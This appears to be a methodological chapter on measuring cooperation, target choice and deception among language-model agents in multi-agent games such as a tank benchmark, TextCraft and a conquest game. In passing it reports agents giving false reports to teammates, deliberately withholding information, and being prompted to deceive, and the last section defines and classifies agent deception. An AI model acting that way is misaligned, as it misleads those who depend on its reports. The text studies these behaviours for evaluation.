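A team's score doesn't show whether its members worked together, since one tank may have done everything. Testers can count how often the agents cooperate. They can also interfere with the team, for example by switching off messages between agents, and see how the results change.

### What a cooperation rate counts

A cooperation rate is the share of opportunities to cooperate that an agent takes, so the tester has to decide what counts as an opportunity and as cooperation. In an invented example, two teammates play a full game of Stage 5 and make 80 decisions each, or 160 in all. They send each other 40 requests for a joint attack and accept 30, of which 12 lead to a joint attack.

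| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent per decision | 40 / 160 | 25% |
| Requests accepted | 30 / 40 | 75% |
| Accepted requests that led to a joint attack | 12 / 30 | 40% |
| Requested joint attacks per decision | 12 / 160 | 7.5% |

A paper could call any of these figures "the cooperation rate". The 75% figure makes the team look highly cooperative, although 18 of its 30 agreements produced no result.

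The measures can also rank teams differently. Suppose another team sends 10 requests, accepts them all and carries out a joint attack each time. Its acceptance rate is 100%, but it makes only 6.25 requested joint attacks per 100 decisions, compared with 7.5 for the team in the table. It is still probably the better team, because it made nearly as many attacks with a quarter of the messages.

None of the four figures shows whether the joint attacks helped. Two tanks may fire at the same harmless NPC tank while an enemy shells their base. The figures also don't count joint attacks made without a request. And many of the 160 decisions weren't opportunities for a joint attack, which makes little sense when the teammates are at opposite ends of the map.

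*BattleAgentBench* logs most of what a tester would need to measure cooperation. In the stages with messages, every answer has to include a cooperation command. But the benchmark reports no cooperation rate, and bases its conclusions about cooperation on scores and a reading of the battle records. A tester could easily count requests from the logs. Acceptances are harder to count because there is no "accept" command, so the tester would have to infer them, perhaps from a command to continue cooperating on the next turn. To find joint attacks, the tester could compare the targets the two tanks name.

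Studies of other games may define cooperation without reference to requests. In an investment game in *CollabSim* (2026), the cooperation rate is the share of investments that go into a common pool. Stricter definitions require a useful result. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) counts a favour only if an agent completes an action that helps another finish its task, so offers, promises and failed attempts don't count. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a kitchen-based test, scores agents separately for starting a collaboration and for responding to one, and gives credit only when the task moves forward. Tank testers could likewise count a joint attack only if it damages the target.

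When a plan needs several agents, individual cooperation rates can overstate how well the team cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, a classic coordination game, each player hunts either a stag or a hare. In a four-player version, everyone gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters get nothing and the hare hunters get 3. If each player independently chooses the stag 80% of the time, the individual cooperation rate is 80%, but all four choose the stag in only 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, of rounds. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) deals with this by reporting a joint cooperation rate alongside the individual one.

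A cooperation rate also depends on who the partners are. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) put small language models into two teams of three for a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Phi-4 cooperated in 13% of rounds when it faced only the rival team, and in 43% when the tournament also included matches between teammates. Teammates met in 6 of those 15 matches, and the researchers attribute most of the rise to these 6. Stage 7 of the tank game allows messages to both teammates and rivals, so testers should report separate cooperation rates for the two groups.

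A high cooperation rate can be a sign of confusion. The model Cogito cooperated in 59% of its rounds against the rival team, far more than the other models. It also did worst on questions about the rules, the state of the game and its opponents' behaviour. Cooperating with a rival gave up points that its own team needed, so Cogito may not have understood what it was doing.

### Unwilling or unable to help

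When an agent rarely helps, the tester needs to know whether it chose not to or tried and failed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separated these causes by automating half of the exchange of information between agents. Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information and worked on tasks that each required four pieces. Agents could ask for and send pieces without penalty, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A simple script that asked for everything it needed and sent everything it was asked for completed 204 tasks, while OpenAI's o3 completed 34.

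Automating part of the exchange showed that o3 could ask for information and finish tasks but failed at sending information. It reached 95% of the script's total when the program answered every request automatically and o3 only had to ask and submit. When the program made all the requests and o3 only had to send the pieces, it reached 15%. The ordinary rates had suggested instead that o3 had trouble doing the work, since it submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, while its helpful replies came to 60% of the requests it received.

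This doesn't prove that every model with the same pattern was unwilling to help. The smaller o3-mini looked very helpful in ordinary play, where its response rate was 95%, but when requests were automated, its output fell from 50% to 17% of the script's total. The program asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of requests. Yadav and colleagues also found explicit decisions to withhold information in the agents' private reasoning, so the number of requests and unwillingness may both have contributed. All eight models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

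Tank testers could use the same method in Stage 5 by replacing the tested model's teammate with a script. If the script carries out every sensible request, the tester can see whether the model asks for useful things. To see whether the model helps, the tester can have the script send sensible requests of its own. These requests should be infrequent, so that the model doesn't fail just because it has too many messages to handle.

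### Switching off the messages

Message ablation means replaying the same game with the agents' messages switched off to measure the messages' effect. This effect can be very large in the simplest cases. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different models play the Stag Hunt with and without a chance to send one word before choosing. Cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them, and the most common word was "stag". Their March 2026 version (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2026) reports 48.3% instead of 96.7%. Messages increased cooperation in both versions, but the size of the effect is less certain than the first version suggested.

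Messages can also raise the cooperation rate but lower the average payoff. In another of their games, players chose how many tokens to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Players could then punish each other by paying to reduce another player's winnings. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Every token in the pot increased the group's total, so the loss must have come from punishment. When the researchers multiplied the pot by 4 instead, messages raised both contributions and payoffs.

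*BattleAgentBench* compares scores in Stages 5 to 7 with and without the cooperation interface. The table covers six of the eleven models. Changes are in average points per game, and a positive number means the model scored more without messages.

| Model | Average with messages | Average without | Change in Stage 5 | Change in Stage 6 | Change in Stage 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2 | 4.9 | −2.0 | −3.7 | −1.3 |
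| GPT-4o mini | 4.1 | 3.8 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +2.0 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 1.0 | 3.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.9 | 2.5 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +5.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.7 | 3.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 0.7 | −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The researchers concluded that cooperation helped only Claude and GPT-4o mini, and was useless or harmful for the rest. The evidence for Claude is fairly good. Without messages, its score fell in all three stages, and it lost about 21 points over nine games, equivalent to roughly four hits on a base. GPT-4o mini lost about 3 points over nine games, less than a single base hit, and did better without messages in Stage 7, so there is little reason to think messages helped it overall.

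The paper's text also claims that every other model improved without messages, but Llama 3 8B's average over fifteen games fell by about 5 points, as much as GPT-4o mini's. That drop could easily be luck, but if GPT-4o mini's counts as evidence of effective cooperation, Llama's should too.

Even Claude's result only partly reflects teamwork. About 11 of its 21 lost points came from Stage 6, where a tank has no teammate and can message only rivals. Yi controlled those rivals and often produced unreadable answers. Claude may have persuaded some of them to help it or leave it alone, or it may have been lucky in three games. In Stage 5, where Claude could talk only to its teammate, it lost about 6 points over three games.

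The weaker models' large gains without messages came almost entirely from Stage 7. GLM-4-Flash scored about 1 point over three games with messages and 18 without. Nine of the eleven models scored more in Stage 7 without messages, including some whose scores had barely changed in the other stages. If the models' messages were simply bad, they should have lowered scores in Stage 5 too. Something else about Stage 7 may have changed when the researchers removed the interface, so a tester should compare the two sets of game records before attributing the difference to cooperation.

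There are two likely reasons a model could score higher without messages. The researchers removed messages for every agent, including the opponents, so the opponents may have played worse. Removing the message interface probably also made answers shorter and easier to format. For example, the share of Qwen2 7B's Stage 6 answers that were readable rose from 63% to 85%. A cleaner ablation would switch off messages for the tested team only and leave the rest of its answer format the same.

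### Chat between teammates in TextCraft

Artiles and colleagues avoided the problem with opponents by pitting a team that could chat against a silent team of the same two models. They tested three pairs of models and ran 24 games for each pair. Teammates in this game see different parts of the map, so they have facts to share as well as plans.

The researchers also measured how chat changed the teams' behaviour. In the last two columns of the table, a positive number means the chatting team had a higher percentage than the silent team.

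| Chatting team | Wins, losses, draws | Army past the midpoint of the map | Turns on which both teammates fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12, 12, 0 | −6.7 points | −4.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15, 8, 1 | +15.7 points | +8.4 points |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 6, 18, 0 | −28.5 points | −10.2 points |

Chat seems to have helped the middle pair, but 15 wins in 24 games is compatible with a true win rate from 43% to 79%, so the result could be luck. The strongest pair's losing record is harder to explain as luck. The behavioural measures fit these results, but winning and losing also affect those measures, because a team whose army has been destroyed can't move it forward or fire.

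Sonnet and Gemini mostly discussed units they already had. In one game, Gemini asked for an attack on a particular square, and two turns later Sonnet sent four soldiers without waiting for the fifth it had wanted. In another, Sonnet found some undefended workers and went after one opponent while Gemini kept fighting the other. They won without firing at the same target. Counting only joint attacks would have given them a cooperation rate of zero in that game, even though they had divided the work well.

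Haiku and DeepSeek lost time to Haiku's false reports of reinforcements. In one loss, Haiku told DeepSeek on turn 37 to hold position, but Haiku's first military unit didn't appear until turn 66. DeepSeek was following the plan, so a high rate of agreement would have hidden the problem here too.

Astra and Fable got into trouble by agreeing to save for additional command centres. Across 24 games, they started only two of these centres and finished one. In 22 games, the chatting team had built less military than the silent team by turn 50. Astra and Fable could also lose despite attacking well together. In one game, their combined assault destroyed an enemy command centre, but Fable lost its base during the attack and Astra lost its base later.

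The team did worst on the King of the Hill map, where it planned an extra command centre in all eight games and lost every one. On the other two maps it won 6 of 16 games, which isn't clearly worse than winning half. The team planned an extra command centre in 15 games overall but fell behind on military production in 22, so something else must have been responsible in at least seven of them. Discussing plans may have slowed the team down in other ways.

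The researchers replayed three of the King of the Hill games from the same starting conditions, but with messages edited so that a teammate objected to the expansion. A language model edited only 16 messages across the three games, and the researchers left the players' orders unchanged. In one case, Fable wrote that it would save for a command centre on the hill. Astra originally agreed and said it needed one too, but in the edited reply it told Fable not to save for one or build one. The rest of the message stayed the same.

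The chatting team won all three games. Its military production by turn 50 averaged 547 against the silent team's 510, compared with 320 against 541 in the eight unedited games. It also had about half as many unspent resources. Both teammates had targeted 17 of the 56 enemy combat units that the chatting team destroyed, compared with 1 of the 24 that the silent team destroyed.

Three wins after eight losses are unlikely to be luck. If the edits made no difference, the chance that all three wins in these eleven games would fall in the three edited games is 1 in 165, or about 0.6%. Even if the team's true win rate on this map was 32%, the highest plausible rate after eight straight losses, it would win three in a row only about 3% of the time. The rise in military production is also consistent with the expansion plan having held the team back.

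The replays leave several other questions open:

- The team's true win rate after the edits could be as low as 44%, so it isn't clear that edited chat is better than silence.
- All three games were on the map where the plan did the most harm, and all had the same two models.
- The edits gave the team good strategic advice as well as breaking up the agreement. Astra and Fable might have done just as well if the same advice had been in their prompts.
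- A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so an unedited replay might also have gone differently. The researchers could check this by replaying the games with no edits, and again with the same number of harmless edits.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that this plan caused much of the damage on this map. It doesn't show that strong models generally agree on bad plans, or that adding an objector would usually help.

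Artiles and colleagues also let the two teammates exchange messages before choosing their orders, so that they didn't have to wait a turn for a reply. Astra and Fable then won 5 of 8 games on King of the Hill. But the exchange required a second model call on every turn, which gave the chatting team more time to think than the silent one. A tester could separate the effect of the messages from that of the extra thinking by giving each silent player a second call to write a private plan.

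### Coordination in a survival game

The tank game and TextCraft reward coordination only when it helps a side score or win. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a test with tasks that require coordination. ALEM extends Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same turn. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a few turns. The game generates new maps and requirements each time, so agents can't rely on a memorised routine.

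Three copies of a model form a team. Each sees only the area around it and specialises as a warrior, forager or miner. The researchers report two scores, each as a percentage of the maximum reward. The base score covers ordinary progress, such as making a tool, and the coordination score covers joint tasks. On harder settings, more tasks need the whole team and handovers have tighter deadlines.

They tested 13 models, all of them older than today's strongest, and compared them with several other kinds of team.

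| Team | Base score, Easy | Coordination score, Easy | Base score, Hard | Coordination score, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 18.0% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3% | 7.3% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Average of the 13 models | 5.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Trained agents | 21.0% | 22.0% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Scripted team | 27.1% | 36.5% | 7.3% | 17.0% |
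| Human team | 25.3% | 28.3% | 24.4% | 18.9% |

Testers need a separate coordination score, as GPT-5.4's results show. On Hard, its base score was twice that of the small model Gemma 4 26B, but its coordination score was less than half of Gemma's. It also traded items more often than any other model, so a tester who measured teamwork by counting trades would have ranked it first.

Gemini coordinated about as well on Hard as the agents trained for a billion steps, although Gemini had only the rules and what it observed during play. The comparison with the scripted team is less informative. The script had access to the whole map, controlled all three players at once and simulated its moves before making them, so its players never had to work out each other's intentions. The researchers had also tuned the script on the test worlds.

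Three of the researchers formed the human team. They played one session on each setting and could talk freely. On Hard they stopped after 455 of the 10,000 steps allowed, with nobody dead, so they might have scored higher if they had kept playing. They also knew the game unusually well, and one session is too few to tell how much of a score was luck. Their scores are useful mainly as evidence that a team can do much better than most of the models did.

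To find out what supported coordination, Tessera and colleagues removed parts of the harness on the Hard setting, one at a time.

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination score | Gemma 4 31B, coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| No messages | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| No private notes | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7% | 5.5% |

Removing messages lowered Gemini's coordination score by about 70% and Gemma's by more than half. It had much less effect on ordinary progress, and Gemma's base score rose slightly. Reducing reasoning lowered both scores for both models. Messages therefore seem to matter mostly for joint tasks, while reasoning helps with the game as a whole. Private notes helped Gemini more than Gemma, perhaps because Gemini used them to plan its next few turns, while Gemma mostly recorded its current situation.

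The agents used messages mainly to announce plans and give instructions. Fewer than 2% of their messages contained a question. The task involves simultaneous actions, so agents need to coordinate their timing. Gemini did this in 36% of its messages, compared with 22% for Gemma. However, another language model sorted the messages into these categories, and nobody checked its labels against human judgements.

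Information in the prompt affected coordination at least as much as messages between agents did. Gemma 4 31B had a coordination score of 0.7% when it was given a guide to the basic game but no explanation of joint tasks. The score rose to 8.8% when the researchers explained joint tasks and marked during play which targets needed more than one agent. Agents could send messages in both conditions, but messages helped little when agents didn't know which tasks required coordination.

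Teams of different models did worse on joint tasks than teams made up of copies of one model. The researchers tested six mixed teams and compared each team's scores with the average its three models scored in single-model teams. All six had lower coordination scores, by 3.3 points on average, but five had higher base scores. The researchers suggest that different models may have trouble aligning how they communicate and plan.

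A mixed team could succeed less often than the average of teams made up of copies of each member, even if its members understood each other perfectly. Suppose a three-agent task requires every member to do its part correctly, and three models do so 90%, 50% and 40% of the time. Teams of copies would succeed 73%, 12.5% and 6.4% of the time, or 31% on average. A mixed team would succeed 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of the time, because the weaker models would hold back the strongest.

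This can't account for everything, because one mixed team did worse than teams made up only of its weakest members. With Gemini as the warrior and two Gemma models in the other roles, the coordination score was 5.0%. Teams that used only one of those Gemma models scored 8.8% and 9.5%. When the roles were rotated to make Gemini the miner, the mixed team's score rose to 8.6%. Each team played only ten games, but the gap suggests that testers should try several role assignments before concluding that two models can't work together.

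### A sequence for testing cooperation

Testers can learn more from these methods by using them in order. Each step changes one thing, so a difference in results is easier to explain. In Stage 5 of the tank game, the sequence could be as follows:

1. **Test one agent alone.** Give a single tank the team's task, against the same opponents. This shows how much of the team's score one competent player could achieve.
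2. **Add a teammate but no messages.** Any improvement comes from having a second tank and from whatever the two can coordinate by watching each other.
3. **Turn on messages for the tested team only.** Keep the opponents silent, and give both teams the same number of model calls.
4. **Edit or replace the messages.** Replay games from the same starting positions and change one kind of message at a time, such as reports of enemy positions or proposals to attack.

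The single-agent test is easy to skip, but it can show when adding teammates lowers performance. In ALEM, one copy of Gemma 4 31B playing alone had a base score of 12.8%. Three copies playing together in the full game scored 7.3%, even though an achievement counted no matter which copy reached it. Without the single-agent result, a tester might have blamed the low team score on poor general ability.

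In the final step, the tester needs two sets of control games, one with the original messages and one with harmless edits. If removing proposals lowers the score but removing position reports doesn't, the benefit probably came from the plans. This is the more likely result in the tank game, where every agent can already see the enemies.

Testers should take the final step even if turning on messages made no difference to the results. Haiku and DeepSeek won exactly half of their games with chat, but their messages helped by making their armies more equal in size and hurt because Haiku's false reports kept DeepSeek waiting. A tester who removed only the false reports might find that the rest of the chat was helping.

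## Recording whom an agent attacks and spares

To count joint attacks, a tester needs a record of which enemy each tank was attacking. The same record can show whether an agent prefers to attack bases or tanks, whether it fires back at tanks that shoot it, and whether it leaves one rival alone. In the stages with alliances, leaving a rival alone may be the clearest sign that a deal is working, but an agent can have many other reasons for it.

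From Stage 3 on, *BattleAgentBench* requires the model to name an enemy tank along with its command, so every readable turn records a stated target. The paper reports only scores and accuracy and does not analyse these targets. The turn in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked tank 5 is a single example. Studying target choice in the tank game therefore requires running it and analysing the logs.

### What to log each turn

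A useful log has five entries for each agent on each turn:

- the targets within reach
- the target the agent named
- the command the game carried out, including any shot
- what the shot hit
- any alliance in force, with its terms

The tester has to define "within reach" before the games begin. A tank fires only in the direction it faces, so a strict definition would include only enemies directly in front of it. Most turns would then have one target or none, and the log would not record the more important choice of which enemy to drive towards. A looser definition could include any enemy that the tank could line up a shot at within three moves.

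The StarCraft tests make these choices easier to record. SMAC has a separate attack action for each enemy unit and blocks those that aren't currently possible, as *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) describes. The unblocked attack actions therefore show which enemies the agent could attack. In Sol and Najjaran's version with messages, each prompt also lists the visible enemies, their distances and whether they are in range.

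An agent doesn't always shoot at the target it names. In one turn, Claude named tank 5 but moved instead of shooting. A shell meant for one tank can hit another that drives into its path, and the tank prompt's instruction to shoot any enemy blocking the way may also lead an agent to hit a tank it didn't name. The answer format calls for a tank's ID and has no option for a base, so an agent firing at a base may name a tank anyway. Testers should so count attacks on bases from the server's record of hits.

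Failed commands also need an entry in the log. If it contained only the actions carried out, a failed attempt to shoot an enemy would look like a decision to spare it. Sol and Najjaran's harness replaces an invalid action with "stop" and logs the error. With one of the prompts, their smallest model gave invalid actions more than a quarter of the time in games without messages.

Testers can check the log against the game state. Artiles and colleagues did this for the three strongest models in TextCraft and found that none of their 19,925 attack orders named a target outside the player's vision. In a tank game, if an agent hits an enemy that the log lists as out of reach, the tester's definition of reach or code is wrong.

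### Measures of target choice

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Share of attacks | Shots at an enemy / all shots at enemies |
| Attack rate | Turns with a shot at an enemy / turns that enemy was within reach |
| Base preference | Shots at bases / all shots at bases or tanks, counting only turns when both were within reach |
| Switching rate | Changes of target / turns when the previous target was still within reach |
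| Retaliation | Attack rate on an enemy just after it attacked, minus the rate at other times |
| Focus fire | Turns when both teammates fired at the same target / turns when both fired |

Most of these measures divide by the number of opportunities to attack, because an agent can reach some enemies on more turns than others during a game.

| Enemy (invented figures) | Turns within reach | Turns with a shot at it | Share of attacks | Attack rate |
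|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 67% | 0.50 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 17% | 0.125 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 17% | 0.25 |

The agent shot at B and C five times each, but it had twice as many chances to shoot at B, so it attacked B half as readily as C.

The rates don't prove that the agent was sparing B, because A may have been drawing its fire. Suppose A was within reach on all 40 turns when B was, and on none of the turns when C was. The agent shot at A on 20 of those 40 turns. On the other 20, it shot at B five times, which is the same rate as for C. The fairest comparison uses only turns when B and C were both within reach and counts how often the agent shot at each.

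One game is also too little evidence. Even if every turn were independent, the 95% intervals would overlap, running from 5% to 26% for B and from 11% to 47% for C. The turns aren't independent, so a tester would need to see the same difference over many games.

If an enemy never came within an agent's reach, the rate at which the agent attacked it is undefined, and recording zero would make the agent look merciful. Artiles and colleagues had this problem with some behavioural measures, such as the success rate of uphill assaults in games with no such assaults. They filled in the average and marked the value as missing.

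Switching and retaliation are also easy to misread. An agent whose target has been destroyed has to choose another, so only switches made while the old target was still available are of much use for measuring its persistence. An enemy that has just fired is probably nearby and lined up, which makes it a convenient target even for an agent that isn't retaliating. A better test of retaliation is whether the agent attacks that enemy more often than another at the same distance that didn't fire.

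Whether a preference for attacking bases or tanks is good or bad depends on the situation. When Claude Sonnet 5 went after undefended workers in one TextCraft game, its team won. In another game, it sent its first reinforcements to attack enemy workers while its teammate's soldiers were dying nearby, and the teammate's army and base fell. A tester needs to know what else was happening to judge such a choice, so it helps that Artiles and colleagues also measured attacks on buildings while enemy units were near.

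The researchers measured focus fire as how often both teammates hit the same square, out of the turns on which both fired. Chat raised this share by 13.5 percentage points for Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro and lowered it by 8.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It rose by 7.5 points for the weakest pair, but this figure covers only 13 of the 24 games.

Teammates can also fire at the same target by coincidence. If two tanks each chose independently among A, B and C in the proportions from the invented example, they would pick the same enemy about half the time (0.67² + 0.17² + 0.17² ≈ 0.5). If only one enemy were within reach, they would always pick the same one. Focus fire is evidence of coordination only when it happens more often than independent choices would produce. Advice in the prompt can also raise the rate. One of Sol and Najjaran's three agents had instructions to focus fire,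 so a high rate for that agent would partly measure how well it followed instructions. Sol and Najjaran published win rates, rewards and errors, but not which targets the agents chose.

### Why an agent might spare B

If an agent attacks B less readily than C over many games, even when both are within reach, an alliance is only one of several possible explanations. Each explanation needs its own control.

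| Possible reason for sparing B | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent has an alliance with B | Replay from the same position without the messages that made the deal |
| B is farther away | Swap the starting positions of B and C |
| A wall protects B | Remove the wall, or put a matching one in front of C |
| B seems less dangerous | Give B and C equal health and put them equally close to the agent's base |
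| B's name or colour | Swap the names, then the colours, of B and C |
| B comes later in the prompt's list | Shuffle the order of the list |
| The prompt advises against changing targets | Remove the advice, or count only the first shot after the old target is gone |

Swapping the starting positions of B and C tests whether the agent spares B because of where B starts. If the agent then spares C instead, position was responsible, but if it still spares B, the reason is something else about B. *BattleAgentBench* varies starting positions only within a small area, so a rival that starts far away does so in every game, and averaging over more games won't remove the effect of position.

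An agent that chooses targets by threat can look just like one that has allied with the enemies it spares. Truels, or duels between three people, are the simplest case. According to *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, each player's best strategy is to aim at the stronger of the two opponents, so the best shot becomes the target of both others. For example, suppose the three hit 80%, 70% and 50% of the time, and a randomly chosen survivor fires each shot. Nobody aims at the weakest player until one of the others is out. The weakest then wins about 40% of the time, the middle player 35% and the best 25%. An observer could easily mistake this pattern for a deal between the weakest player and each of the other two.

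An agent may also stop sparing a rival because its own position has improved. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a study of language models playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, found that as models gained dominance, they increasingly saw all the other players as enemies. To check whether a deal protected B, a tester should therefore compare turns on which the agent was about equally far ahead or behind.

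Swapping names is useful because names and speaking order can affect how models treat each other. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) ran 14,000 games of a small version of Mafia, in which three surviving players talk and then vote on whom to arrest. Players named Bob did 2.2 percentage points better than players named Diana. Speaking order mattered more, with detectives gaining 7.1 points when they spoke last. By the formula used earlier for win rates, reliably detecting a 2.2-point difference would take about 8,000 games per name. Few tank testers could run that many, but they can cancel out the effect without extra games by assigning names at random.

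Labels that identify a group can have a much larger effect. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents vote on which member to remove. The agents ran on models from up to five families, and the whole group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by favouring its own family. The researchers measured how closely the factions matched the labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

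When agents saw each other's model family, the match was between 0.55 and 0.76. It was still between 0.55 and 0.69 when the researchers shuffled the labels to make them false, and factions also formed around arbitrary colours. Without labels, the match was at most 0.08. The agents were therefore responding to the labels, not to similarity between models of the same family.

Del Giudice and colleagues identified factions by which peers' votes an agent adopted, not by whom it voted to remove. The match scores use raw counts of adopted votes, so they don't account for how many opportunities an agent had to follow each peer. In a separate test, the researchers divided the number of times an agent followed a peer's vote by the number of times that peer had contacted it. By this measure too, agents with visible labels followed peers with the same label more readily. These results are a good reason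 to swap team colours in a tank game and to avoid revealing in the prompt which model controls which tank.

With three enemies, there are six ways to assign each of the names, colours, positions and places in the list, or 1,296 combinations. A tester doesn't need to play them all, because shuffling all four independently before each game will balance them over many games. The tester can then run the controls for alliances, walls, threat and the prompt's advice separately.

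### Attacks and negotiations in Cooperate to Compete

O'Neill and colleagues built their conquest game, Cooperate to Compete, around alliances that form and break. Its map has ten territories in four regions, plus two chokepoints that control movement across the middle. Each of the four players has a secret objective to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

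On each turn, a player places new armies and can then attack neighbouring territories as often as it likes, except on its first turn. It can also start one private negotiation of up to eight messages and give up to two armies to an opponent. Dice rolls determine the outcome of each attack, which destroys at most two armies in total.

The agents ran on six models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 mini, and Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. O'Neill and colleagues ran 1,136 games, 82 of them with one human player and three agents. They reused starting positions across conditions, so a lucky start can't easily explain differences between conditions.

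The "mixed agents" in the table come from all six models. The instructed agents come from the same six models, with a line of strategic advice added to their prompts. Separation is the researchers' measure of how much a player's negotiating partners differ from the opponents it attacks.

| Player | Starting positions | Win rate | Opponents approached to negotiate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
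| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 44.6% | 1.88 | 0.84 |
| Humans | 82 | 41.5% | 1.94 | 0.85 |
| Mixed agents | 82 | 22.0% | 1.60 | 0.93 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 162 | 32.7% | 1.75 | 0.87 |
| Told to seek military support | 162 | 30.9% | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Told to bargain harder | 162 | 30.9% | 1.62 | 0.90 |
| Mixed agents | 162 | 22.2% | 1.51 | 0.93 |
| Told to keep one partner | 162 | 16.7% | 1.20 | 0.96 |
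| Unable to negotiate | 162 | 12.3% | – | – |

Humans were also less willing to help their rivals. They promised military support 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 for the mixed agents.

An agent that couldn't negotiate won significantly less often, but the reason is unclear because the other three players could still talk to each other. The isolated agent may have lost because it couldn't ask anyone to spare it, or because its rivals agreed to attack it together. O'Neill and colleagues counted each player's attacks on each opponent, which could help distinguish these explanations, but they published the counts only as part of the separation measure. Their results therefore don't show directly whether negotiating led players to attack each other less.

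The separation measure adds up, over a player's three opponents, the smaller and the larger of two counts, the attacks it made on that opponent and the negotiations it started with them:

separation = 1 − (sum of the smaller counts / sum of the larger counts)

O'Neill and colleagues interpret humans' lower separation as a sign that they move more readily between cooperating with an opponent and fighting them, but it could also result from humans negotiating more often. Suppose a player attacks each of three opponents five times and starts one negotiation with each. Its separation is 1 − 3/15, or 0.8. If it starts three negotiations with each instead, its separation falls to 1 − 9/15, or 0.4. The player treats all its opponents alike in both cases, so the difference comes only from how often it negotiates. Converting both counts to shares before comparing them would remove this effect, giving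 a separation of 0 in both cases.

The attack counts also need adjusting for opportunity. A player can attack only its neighbours, so it may never fight a distant player, whether or not they have a deal. Because one attack destroys so few armies, capturing a well-defended territory can take several attacks, which makes its owner look like a favourite target. A better attack rate would divide the number of turns on which a player attacked an opponent by the number of turns on which the two shared a border.

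Even that rate would miss attacks that an agent persuades another player to make. In one game the researchers describe, Yellow was allied with both Blue and Green, then betrayed Green by persuading Blue to attack it. Yellow's own attacks would not reveal this, so a tester also has to log requests to attack a third player.

Much of the information needed already exists. The researchers had GPT-5.2 extract each agreement from the negotiations, including its duration, any exceptions and the targets of joint attacks. They plan to release the games played only by agents. With those records, another researcher could compare how often neighbours attacked each other before, during and after a non-aggression pact.

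## Measuring deception

Suppose Red and Green agree in Stage 6 of the tank game (the four-way free-for-all) to attack Blue together and leave each other alone until Blue is out. Ten turns later, Blue is still fighting and one of Green's shells hits Red's base. The alliance is over. Green may have lied when it made the deal, but it could also have changed its plan afterwards, missed a shot at Blue or mistaken Red's base for Blue's.

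### Four explanations for one shell

All four cases have the same score, but they differ in what Green intended when it made the deal and when it fired.

| Explanation | Green's reasoning when it agreed (invented) | Green's reasoning when it fired (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Attack Red as soon as its tank leaves | Red's tank has left, so attack its base |
| Change of plan | Leave Red alone until Blue is out | Red's base is open, so attack it now |
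| Failed manoeuvre | Leave Red alone until Blue is out | Hit Blue's tank, which is in front of Red's base |
| Misread map | Leave Red alone until Blue is out | Hit Blue's base, at coordinates that are in fact Red's |

Only the lie counts as deception, because Green was trying to make Red believe something Green thought was false. A change of plan can become deception later. If Green decides on turn 35 to attack Red, then tells Red on turn 36 that the deal still holds, Green is deceiving Red from turn 36 on.

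To tell these cases apart, a tester needs four records:

- the agent's private reasoning, as evidence of what it believed and intended
- its messages, including what it left out of them
- its actions
- the effect on the listener, such as whether Red left its base unguarded because it trusted Green

Without the last record, a tester can't tell a successful deception from a failed attempt. Searching the messages for false statements isn't enough either. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways language models mislead, separates strategic fabrication (making things up to advance a goal) from strategic omission (leaving things out to advance a goal). It also covers hallucination, where a model produces something false without any such purpose.

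*BattleAgentBench* permits betrayal but does not score deception. A hit on an ally's base earns the same five points as a hit on any other base, and the scoring does not count broken promises or false messages. The prompt mentions that an agent can cooperate with one enemy to eliminate others, but does not specify whether the agent should keep its word.

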